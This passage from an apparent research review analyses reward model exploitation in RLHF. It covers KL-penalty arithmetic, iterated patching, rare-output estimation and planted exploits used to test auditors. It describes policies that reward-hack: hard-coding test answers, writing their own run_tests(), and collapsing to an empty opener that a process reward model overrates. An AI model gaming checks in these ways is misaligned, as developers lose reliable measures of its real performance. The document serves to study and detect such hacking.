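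The theorem proves that these four cases exist, not that most patches fail or that benchmarks are uninformative. It also depends on the audit distribution differing from the distribution of the reference policy's outputs. If developers audited a large sample of those outputs, they could in principle weight each one by exp(score/β) and calculate what the trained policy would do. With a small β, though, a few very high-scoring responses would dominate the calculation, and the sample might contain none of the exploits that matter.

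Tests based only on rankings can also miss a patch that changes the policy by changing the scale of the scores. Doubling every score, for example, leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

### What published fixes have shown

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that its method worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' own retests. Another 12 reported that trained policies improved, but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on true quality in trained policies.

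The retests applied two methods for removing length bias to five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses on a chat benchmark. But best-of-n chooses between responses to the same prompt, and among those, the four newest reward models now penalised longer responses. In three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. Win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others. The second method, from earlier work by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, still improved true quality on four of the five reward models.

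A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome if they have, in addition to the audit distribution, outputs from the policy trained on the original reward and from the one trained on the patched reward. They measure true quality and every listed spurious feature on both sets of outputs, and the changes in the averages identify the outcome. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes.

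The condition is demanding because developers find it hard to measure true quality on a trained policy's outputs. It also can't rule out substitution onto a feature that isn't on the list. As a practical version, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two reference policies, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Patching with the policy's own outputs

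In each round of iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on them, and train a policy again. Policy training serves as the search for outputs the reward model overrates, and retraining on the new comparisons serves as the patch.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* followed this process for four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. Over-optimisation became milder over the rounds. In the first, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every design tested.

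Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data, which also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's data also did much better than the first one, with no more comparisons, so it helps to label what the policy currently writes.

Average scores understated the remaining problem. The reward model's average moved closer to the gold model's with each round, but the full distributions of scores diverged again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

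Repairing the reward model did not reliably fix the policy. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

These results may overstate how well patching works with human labels, because the same gold model labelled the data and graded the policies. Human labellers can approve persuasive wrong answers, and a new round of comparisons would then reinforce the exploit it was meant to remove.

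## Do exploits found by probing predict what policies learn?

An exploit found by probing predicts what a policy will learn only if training can lead the policy to it. Training can often do this for short, fluent exploits, and policies have learned several of them. A KL penalty of ordinary strength probably keeps policies from learning to produce long gibberish, even when the reward model scores it far above any real answer.

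The case for taking every exploit seriously is that training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats a reward model as a helper, a system that developers use to train or check their main one. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high in reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium in imitation learning. The main system is equally able to exploit the helper in both cases, but only reinforcement learning gives it a strong incentive to do so.

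The opposing view is that probes search among outputs that no trained policy produces. The two most successful predictions described so far avoid this problem by starting from exploits that the initial policy already produces, whereas many probes measure only how high a score can go. Luo and colleagues' check for robots was right in all nine studies, and Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure identified the first exploit to take over in all 12 runs where one did.

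### How much improbability a high score can offset

The optimum of KL-penalised training shows which exploits a high score can make common. Let A be all the exploits of some kind and B all the ordinary answers to the same prompt. If the answers within each group score about the same, then at the optimum

log odds of A against B = log odds under the reference policy + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The reference policy almost always writes ordinary answers, so the exploit's log odds under that policy are roughly its log probability. The exploit becomes more common than all ordinary answers together when its score advantage, divided by β, exceeds its negative log probability under the reference policy, measured in nats. Each additional nat means an output is about 2.7 times less likely.

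Zhang and colleagues found gibberish by scrambling an attacker's vocabulary. It scored 43.78 on average, 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, this advantage offsets a 526-nat difference in log-probability, so the gibberish could start out 10^228 times less likely than an ordinary answer and still become equally common.

That is a huge allowance, but long gibberish needs far more. Kwa and colleagues used a token-level attack to find a high-scoring text of 133 tokens, and measured its log probability under Llama 2-chat as about −1,340 nats, or −10 nats per token. At that rate, a 2,048-token response, the longest Zhang and colleagues allowed, would need about 20,600 nats.

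| β | Nats offset by 26.3 points | Tokens this pays for at 10 nats each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 132 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 526 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 2,630 | 263 |
| 0.001 | 26,300 | 2,630 |

For the full response, the break-even β is about 0.0013. Above that, the optimal policy still writes ordinary answers, even though the reward model scores gibberish higher.

These figures are rough because Zhang and colleagues didn't report how likely their gibberish is under an ordinary language model. It repeats itself a lot, which makes it easier to predict. If the first 200 tokens had a surprisal of 10 nats each and the rest only 0.1, the total would be about 2,200 nats. The optimum would still exclude the gibberish at β = 0.05 but would favour it at β = 0.01. The existence of similar exploits also makes this kind of output more likely, because their probabilities add together. If any of ten equally likely tokens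 worked at every position, the combined surprisal would be about 4,700 nats lower than that of a single exploit.

However, the exploit gains less than the average advantage on some prompts. For the story about a girl and her dog, the gibberish beat GPT-5's answer by only 13.1 points, which offsets 262 nats at β = 0.05. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, so a penalty that is strict for one reward model may be weak for another.

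A penalty can fail in a different way if extreme scores aren't rare enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. It does so by very rarely writing an extremely overrated response, and its true quality need not improve. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality.

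Their measurements mostly suggested light tails. The scores that one 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, though its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Sampling can't rule out heavy tails, because no feasible sample would contain a response as unlikely as the text they found by direct search, which had a log probability of −1,340 nats. But a policy that wrote that text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward.

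### What changes when the penalty is weak or absent

As β approaches zero, the reference policy's probabilities matter less, and the optimal policy outputs whatever the reward model scores highest. A β of 0.001, which some recent training runs use, would be low enough on Skywork's score scale for the optimal policy to favour the 2,048-token gibberish.

The policy still has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it. An exploit expected to appear once in a run of 76,800 sampled responses has an improbability of only 11 nats, so the initial policy would almost never write anything much less likely. To reach less likely exploits, training needs a series of intermediate outputs, each likely enough to be sampled and each scoring higher than the last.

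Zhang and colleagues' scrambled vocabulary gave their attacker such a route. The attacker wrote gibberish from the start, and about 1 percent of its responses already beat GPT-5's answer. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers and would have to pass through partly garbled ones, which probably score worse. Those lower scores would help keep it away from gibberish even without the penalty. But developers who drop the penalty rely on the policy's search failing to find high-scoring gibberish, and a longer run or more varied sampling could make it succeed.

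### Probing two reward models and then training on them

Tiwari and colleagues come close to a direct test because they both attacked process reward models and trained policies on those models' scores, but they didn't run every experiment on every model.

| Reward model | Score on held-out flawed solutions, before and after 100 added tokens | Result of training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 → 0.924 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy 3–4% |
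| Skywork-7B | 0.320 → 0.377 | Not tested |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 → 0.245 | Reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's scores as reward. The token attack correctly indicated that Skywork-1.5B was exploitable, but it missed Qwen-7B's vulnerability. With Qwen-7B as the reward model, the policy collapsed within 100 steps to the empty sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

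The sentence was easy for training to reach. Suppose the initial policy opens with it in one response out of 50, and stops there in one out of 10,000 of those. The whole response then has a probability of one in 500,000, or a surprisal of about 13 nats. If ordinary attempts score 0.3 and the empty sentence scores 1.0, the difference in reward offsets 14 nats at a β of 0.05, which is enough to make the sentence more common than all other responses combined. Training could also reach it gradually, because each claim the policy leaves out removes one chance of a wrong step.

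A developer could have found this exploit by submitting the sentence manually. Zhao and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that similar openers fool LLM judges. The token attack couldn't find it because that attack had to keep the flawed solutions.

### Did edited solutions predict the outcome?

Tiwari and colleagues tested the two 7-billion-parameter models with unrelated questions and false assumptions. These edits were part of a larger set that also included changes in wording that a good process reward model should ignore.

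| Edit | Qwen-7B, average change in score | Skywork-7B, average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

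Changes in style didn't affect either model's scores, but the results for errors are less clear because the paper is inconsistent. Its text and plots show a larger drop for Skywork-7B when the question is mismatched, typically 0.8, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen-7B. Skywork-7B's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15 percent of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. The test therefore can't reliably show which model is better at detecting a mismatched question.

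Qwen-7B's scores change little when the question is removed, which fits what happened in training. A model that scores a solution almost the same without the question is probably scoring individual steps rather than progress towards an answer, and an empty sentence has no steps to mark down. But this is an explanation after the fact, since the researchers didn't use the test to predict what would happen.

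If Skywork's two sizes behave alike, the style results would have led to a wrong prediction about what a policy learns. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that a policy couldn't gain much through wording. But when Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions from the policy trained against Skywork-1.5B, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The smaller model may be more sensitive to style, or training may have led the policy to unusual wording that the ordinary solutions didn't contain. Running both tests on the same model would help separate these explanations.

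### How much of the reward was exploitation?

The rephrasing experiment used AIME 2025 problems, on which the untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246. Training raised the average by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 percent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed share to style and call the remaining 57 percent the content component.

A gain that survives rephrasing doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. GPT-4o changed the wording and sentence structure but kept the mathematics, so a rephrased solution could still earn credit for having many steps, elaborate equations or a definite final answer, even if all of it was wrong. The 43 percent could also be off in the other direction, because GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes or phrases that the reward model scores low. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions with the same tool would have shown how much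 of the drop came from the rewriting.

Low accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, and GRPO can't reinforce correct solutions that are never sampled. Even a perfect reward model might have left accuracy near zero. AIME 2024 has 30 problems across its two papers, so 3 to 4 percent is about one problem. Training the same policy with the answer key as its reward would have shown how much improvement was possible.

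The high reward is still a clear failure of the reward model. Skywork's model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so if 4 percent of solutions are correct, its average should be about 0.04, but it was above 0.8. The policy's weakness explains why it didn't learn mathematics, but not why the reward model scored its wrong solutions so highly. If accuracy on the 2025 problems was equally low, most of the surviving 57 percent was exploitation too.

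### Predicting when reward hacking takes over

Even when developers know that a policy can reach an exploit, they may not know how soon the exploit will dominate its behavior. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this before training starts. Their experiments score the policy with flawed tests of computer programs rather than with a reward model, but the policy faces the same choice between doing the task and exploiting the score.

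They trained Qwen3 models to solve programming problems in two environments. In one, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests() without showing it, and the policy can earn full reward by writing its own version that passes. In the other, the policy can hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt. A correct solution earns the same reward as a successful hack. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks.

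Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more often before training can take much longer to reach this point than one that hacks less often. When they started from the same policy and changed only the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem or the learning rate, the onset shifted substantially. It also differed between repeated runs with identical settings.

The number of responses matters because a rare hack has to appear before training can reinforce it. If a policy hacks once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 responses contains a hack 1.6 percent of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2 percent of the time. Problem order matters partly because correct solutions compete with hacks. Putting easy problems first led to early hacking, perhaps because the hard problems, where correct solutions are rare, came later.

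The KL-penalised optimum can't explain these differences. Since a hack and a correct solution earn equal reward, their odds on each problem would be the same at the optimum as they were initially, whatever the order of the problems. SimHack instead simulates the path that training takes. For every problem, it keeps the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from the untrained policy's responses.
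2. Pick the problems that the training plan would use next and randomly draw outcomes for them.
3. Give each outcome an advantage by comparing its reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those not drawn.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the planned run, then simulate the whole run again to get a range of onset times.

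In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ a · old probabilities + b

where a strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and b adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn. SimHack learns from real runs how strongly a hack on one problem encourages hacking on each of the others, so the simulation can show a hack spreading.

### How well the simulation works

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. They compared 100 simulations of each plan with real runs. As a baseline, they used five real runs of each plan to predict the median of five others.

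| Method | Average error in median onset (%) | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5 | 0.67 |

SimHack can beat real runs because onset times vary so much that the median of five runs is unreliable. But it was hardly better than the baseline at predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. One plan also lowers the average error of both methods, because each had an error of exactly zero on it. Probably none of the runs under that plan reached onset, since runs that never do are counted as reaching it at the final step. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the baseline.

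The predictions helped in choosing a training plan. Deng and colleagues designed several problem orders, picked the four that looked best in simulation and tested them in real runs. On average, hacking began 96.6 percent later than with four baseline orders, and accuracy before it started was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The baselines included the easy-first order, so the improvement over a typical random order may be smaller.

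SimHack also identifies the problems from which hacking spreads most. One high-ranking problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. In one response, the policy hard-coded the answer 580986 for a five-by-five grid and returned zero for most other sizes. Hard-coding was initially much rarer than faulty programs that happened to pass the visible examples, but it eventually dominated. This differs from Lyu and colleagues' finding that the exploit with the most rewarded examples dominates. A likely reason is that hard-coding works on nearly every problem, while each faulty program passes by a separate accident.

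The method takes less compute than testing many plans directly, but more than the simulation alone. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities also required sampling 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. This is roughly as many as 20 training runs generate, although sampling takes less compute than training.

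SimHack can't discover exploits. It needs earlier runs on the same problems, a program that detects the hacks, and examples of how they spread. A probe could supply the list of exploits, and a simulation like this could estimate which ones to fix first, which would be useful if developers can't fix them all. According to Deng and colleagues, an August 2026 post by Anthropic reported that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them.

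### Does only the final policy matter?

A more basic objection is that a reward model doesn't need to be robust if the policy it trained turns out well. Developers release the policy, and its users never see the reward model's scores. Any reward model will fail under enough optimisation, but developers can collect new human labels during training, fix the latest exploit and continue. On this view, exploits mainly mean that developers need more labels to reach the same result. Obvious exploits also make a product worse, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them.

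This is a good argument against judging a reward model by its worst error on any possible text. If the policy never writes 2,000 tokens of gibberish, a high score for gibberish does not harm the policy. It also explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce useful chatbots with reward models that are easy to fool.

The argument depends on corrections arriving in time. Fresh labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a policy can go from giving ordinary answers to giving an empty sentence in under 100 training steps. Developers can pause training and relabel, but only if they notice the problem. Long training runs that teach new skills may also need far more corrections than short ones that mostly adjust tone.

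It also assumes that the labellers can recognise bad answers. If they accept persuasive errors, as Wen and colleagues' raters often did, the result is a lasting error in the policy rather than just a loss of efficiency.

Another reply is that learning an exploit may change the policy in ways that later corrections don't undo. The attacker that Beigi and colleagues trained only to cheat on programming tests also became more sycophantic. But it spent a whole run looking for exploits, so the result doesn't show that a brief episode in ordinary training would do the same. The experiments on iterated RLHF are more relevant, because restarting from the original policy worked better than trying to repair the latest one. Developers can therefore avoid much of this risk by returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared, though they then have to repeat the training.

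The argument doesn't apply when developers keep using the reward model after training, for example to choose the best of several answers or to block harmful ones. The reward model's errors then affect users directly, and people may search for exploits.

Even when only the policy is released, someone has to check whether it turned out well. For ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, that check came only after release. Comparing the reward for outputs with and without creature metaphors could have revealed the reward signal's preference for them earlier, if someone had thought to test for it.

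## What does a failed search show?

A search that finds no exploits is easiest to interpret when it consists of random sampling. Suppose a developer samples n responses independently, checks each one and finds no exploits. If exploits make up a share p of everything the policy writes, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

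because −log 0.05 is about 3. A higher rate would have produced at least one exploit in more than 95 percent of samples of this size, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 clean responses, exploits could still make up 0.1 percent of what the policy writes.

Even a rate of 0.1 percent matters, because developers use reward models on very large numbers of responses. At that rate, best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one exploit 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000), and selects it if it outscores the other responses. A training run that samples 76,800 responses would include about 77 exploits. Keeping the chance of drawing an exploit below 1 percent for best-of-1,000 requires a rate below one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean responses to establish.

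The 63 percent figure assumes that exploits are equally common on every prompt, which is the worst case for best-of-n. If one prompt in 1,000 always produced exploits and the others never did, the average rate would be the same, but drawing more responses would not produce exploits on the other 999 prompts.

The bound also holds only if the checker recognises every exploit. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters caught only about 35 percent of the wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF. With checkers like that, 3,000 apparently clean responses would be consistent with an exploit rate of almost 0.3 percent.

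### Why the bound doesn't cover a trained policy

The bound holds only for the policy and prompts that produced the sample, and training changes the policy. Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in 100,000 responses, and the exploit scores 1 point higher than ordinary answers. A sample of 3,000 responses will miss it 97 percent of the time. If KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 then reaches its optimum, the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and it makes up 18 percent of the trained policy's responses.

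Low error on a test set has the same limitation. Suppose the reward model overrates this exploit by 2 points and scores everything else perfectly. Its average error is 0.00002 points on the reference policy's responses and 0.36 points on the trained policy's. The average error on a test set can be low because every error is small or because the large errors fall on rare outputs, which training can make common.

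This is consistent with the robot-arm experiment by Tien and colleagues, in which a reward model with 96.6 percent test accuracy produced a policy that reached its target only 10 percent of the time. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem on patches also implies that knowing the true quality of every output in a fixed test set may not be enough to predict how training will turn out.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

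A developer who finds no exploits in 3,000 responses can't tell whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such rates without drawing billions of samples.

One way is importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution q, chosen to make the rare event more common, and then corrects for the change:

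rate = average of hit(x) · p(x) / q(x), over samples x drawn from q

Here p is the original distribution, and hit(x) is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, a hit on that input gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Importance sampling still has to find some inputs that produce the event, so it fails when the search finds none. Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any. Its main version records the model's last internal vector for each of n random inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial vectors and counts how many would produce the event.

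They tested both approaches on small language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input made the model output a particular token, which happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they used about 4.3 billion random samples to determine the true rates. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both did better than plain sampling.

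The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the events were single tokens, so the results may not extend to realistic text. For a reward model, the input x would be a response written by the reference policy, and Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the source of inputs. But the method also needs an automatic test for a hit, meaning a response with a high score and low true quality, and only the score is easy to test.

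In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from chat models. They added a vector to each model's internal activations that made harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

They also measured how misleading a small sample can be. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it wrote one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

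A language model judged the answers, and some of these hits may be its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests would have at least one hit even if every answer were harmless. Its actual error rate was probably lower, because only 17.9 percent of requests had a hit with another model, Olmo-3-7B. If the judge was equally reliable on both models, it wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000, which is too few to explain most of Llama's hits.

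For exploits, the equivalent would be to steer the policy towards a known kind of exploit and reweight the results. The estimate could still miss kinds of exploit that the steered policy rarely produces.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how the worst case grows with the number of prompts. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour. They then transform the ten highest probabilities and fit a line to them. A straight line on the transformed scale means that −log(probability) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

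Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 10^−8 for the worst prompt in 100 and 10^−6 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 10^−4.5 for the worst in 10,000 and about 10^−3.4 for the worst in 100,000. The trend is visible even though no prompt in the original sample came close to producing the behaviour.

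Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34 percent of the time. They tested it on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they started with.

The method assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones and that the model stays the same. A developer could therefore use it to estimate how often the current policy will write exploits across a million prompts, but not how often it will do so after further training.

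### When an optimised search finds nothing

An optimised search, such as a token-level attack or a trained attacker, can find exploits that are far too rare to turn up by sampling. But when such a search fails, there is no equivalent of the 3/n rule, because nobody can calculate how often the search would miss an exploit that exists.

The value of a failed search depends on this unknown miss rate. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a reward model has a serious exploit. If the attacker succeeds on 90 percent of vulnerable models, a failed search lowers that chance to 9 percent. If it succeeds on only 20 percent, a failed search lowers the chance only to 44 percent. Tiwari and colleagues' token attack failed on Qwen-7B, yet a policy trained on that model's scores collapsed into an exploit within 100 steps.

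Researchers who study image classifiers have repeatedly judged a defence to be strong because the attack they tested it with was weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, for instance through a processing step that has no gradient or through random changes to the image. The classifiers were still easy to fool, but standard attacks could no longer find the images that fooled them.

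Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks for these defences. When a step had no gradient, they ran it normally but used the gradient of a smooth approximation. When the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. One of the two defences that didn't hide gradients was a form of adversarial training, which kept the classifier's accuracy at 47 percent under attack.

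They also list signs that an attack is failing because of a problem with the attack itself. The table gives reward-model counterparts for four of these signs.

| Sign of a failing attack on an image classifier | Counterpart for a reward model |
|---|---|
| An attack without gradients does better than one with them | Training on scores alone finds higher-scoring text than a gradient search |
| The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit | A search that may write any text can't match the score of a good answer |
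| Random changes find errors that the attack misses | Random or handwritten text scores higher than the attacker's text |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Allowing longer strings doesn't raise the score |

Two of these signs appear in Tiwari and colleagues' results. Doubling the string to 100 tokens didn't help on Skywork-7B. On Qwen-7B, policy training found higher-scoring text than the gradient search did, though only the search had to keep the flawed solutions.

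Custom attacks later became standard in tests of new defences, but these tests could still overstate robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, almost all of which had already been tested with attacks meant to be adapted to them. Its new attacks reduced the accuracy of all 13 below what the original papers had claimed. They used well-known tools and were simpler than the original attacks, but no single attack would have worked on every defence.

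The original attacks often pursued the wrong objective, so they could have failed even with a perfect optimiser. For example, Adv-RM's reward steers its attacker away from responses that both reward models overrate, so more training would not help it find them.

The same thing has happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) describe attacks on 12 defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

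A policy in training has less access than these attackers, but it also adapts to whatever reward model it is trained against, because that model's scores guide every update. A fixed list of old exploits is therefore a weak test of a retrained reward model.

### What a finding of light tails can rule out

Kwa and colleagues' measurement of light tails was also a failed search. They looked for scores extreme enough to defeat a KL penalty and found no clear evidence of them.

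Their proof that heavy-tailed scores defeat a KL penalty works by constructing a policy. Choose a very high score t, raise the chance of scoring above t to 10/t, and otherwise leave the reference policy's behaviour as it was. If the reference policy's average is zero, the new average is at least about 10, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) · log((10/t) / P(score > t))

where P is the probability under the reference policy. If P is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the divergence is 0.16 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain 10 points at almost no cost. If P is e^−t, the divergence stays at about 10 nats for both values of t, and the penalty keeps working.

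The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say this depends on how training proceeds.

On the larger reward model, the best text from the token-level search scored 2.24, while a chat model's responses averaged 0.33. That gain is far too small to offset how improbable the text is.

This is limited evidence about current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested only two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails. By the 3/n rule, their sample of 16,000 ordinary responses could have missed any kind of extreme output that occurs less than once in about 5,300 responses. The gibberish that scored 43.78 on a newer reward model doesn't prove that the model's scores are heavy-tailed, because a heavy tail also requires that high scores not be too improbable.

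A reward model with light tails can still have serious exploits. Qwen-7B's scores can't exceed 1, so they can't have a heavy tail, but training against them still reduced the policy to producing an empty sentence. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem about light tails also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of true quality. They doubt this holds in practice because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as the reward rose.

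It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes large random errors on responses with quality between −1 and 1, and none on the rest. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly finds middling responses with lucky errors, so quality never rises far. (The paper says that average quality approaches 0, but it should approach 1, because a response near the top of the middle range needs less luck.)

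Developers can also change the penalty instead of relying on light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in the probability of rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 version would be about 11.5 nats for t = 1,000 and 18.4 nats for t = 1,000,000, so the penalty for the trick grows with t. In the paper's experiments, which included token-level attacks on a reward, this penalty restrained extreme scores better than KL did.

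### Measuring what the attacker would have found

Developers can measure an attacker's miss rate directly by planting exploits. For example, a developer could add 5 points to the score of any response that contains a certain phrase, then run the search without telling the attacker about the phrase. By the 3/n rule, an attacker that recovers all of 30 different planted exploits probably misses fewer than 10 percent of exploits like them.

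*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test of systems that monitor training for exploitation. The researchers added a bonus to a judge's reward without disclosing it to six detectors. When the policy learned to praise its own answers, the detectors' estimates of when this began ranged from 15 steps too early to 12 steps too late. When it learned to overuse the word "empower", the estimates were 16 to 104 steps too late, and one detector identified response length as the cause instead. A detector can therefore detect a problem without identifying its cause.

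The planted exploits also have to be as hard to find as real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on language models with planted biases about race, gender and age. When the models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning used the bias 79 percent of the time for race, 44 percent for gender and 9 percent for age. Automated auditors' scores for finding the biases followed nearly the same order. A recovery rate for the race bias would have greatly overstated the auditors' chance of finding the age bias. Wang and colleagues also found their planted biases harder to recover when few sampled responses had the attribute.

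Repeating a search increases the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a find. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), auditors recovered a language model's planted preference for owls in 28 of 30 sessions. The paper warns against calling a model biased whenever one of many sessions reports a bias, because a single report may come from a quirk of that conversation. It instead counts the sessions in which auditors find the same preference. False alarms are less of a problem in a search for exploits if someone checks each response separately.

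The attacker should also be at least as strong as the planned training. One way to test this is to run both against an older reward model. If training finds exploits that the attacker missed, the attacker's failure on the new model means little. A short failed attack is also weak evidence about a long training run. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation used by attacks on language models in arithmetic operations, and the same measure could be used to compare an attack with a training run. But more computation can't make up for a badly chosen attack, and the paper notes that attacks tailored to the defences would probably have shown less robustness.

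Finally, the search has to cover the outputs that training will produce. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find behaviour too rare to matter and still miss common failures because it searched in the wrong place. Sampling from the policy at several points during training avoids much of this problem.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. Training to the optimum can then multiply an exploit's odds by at most e^10, or about 22,000. A developer relying only on the reference policy's responses would need about 66 million samples with no exploits to show that exploits will stay below 0.1 percent of responses after training.

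The developer could instead lower β in five stages, so that each stage multiplies an exploit's odds by at most e², or about 7.4. If a check of 3,000 responses finds no exploits before a stage begins, exploits should make up no more than about 0.7 percent of responses when it ends. Checking 3,000 responses before each stage takes 15,000 checks. The calculation assumes that each stage reaches its optimum and that the checker recognises every exploit, and either assumption may fail in a real training run.
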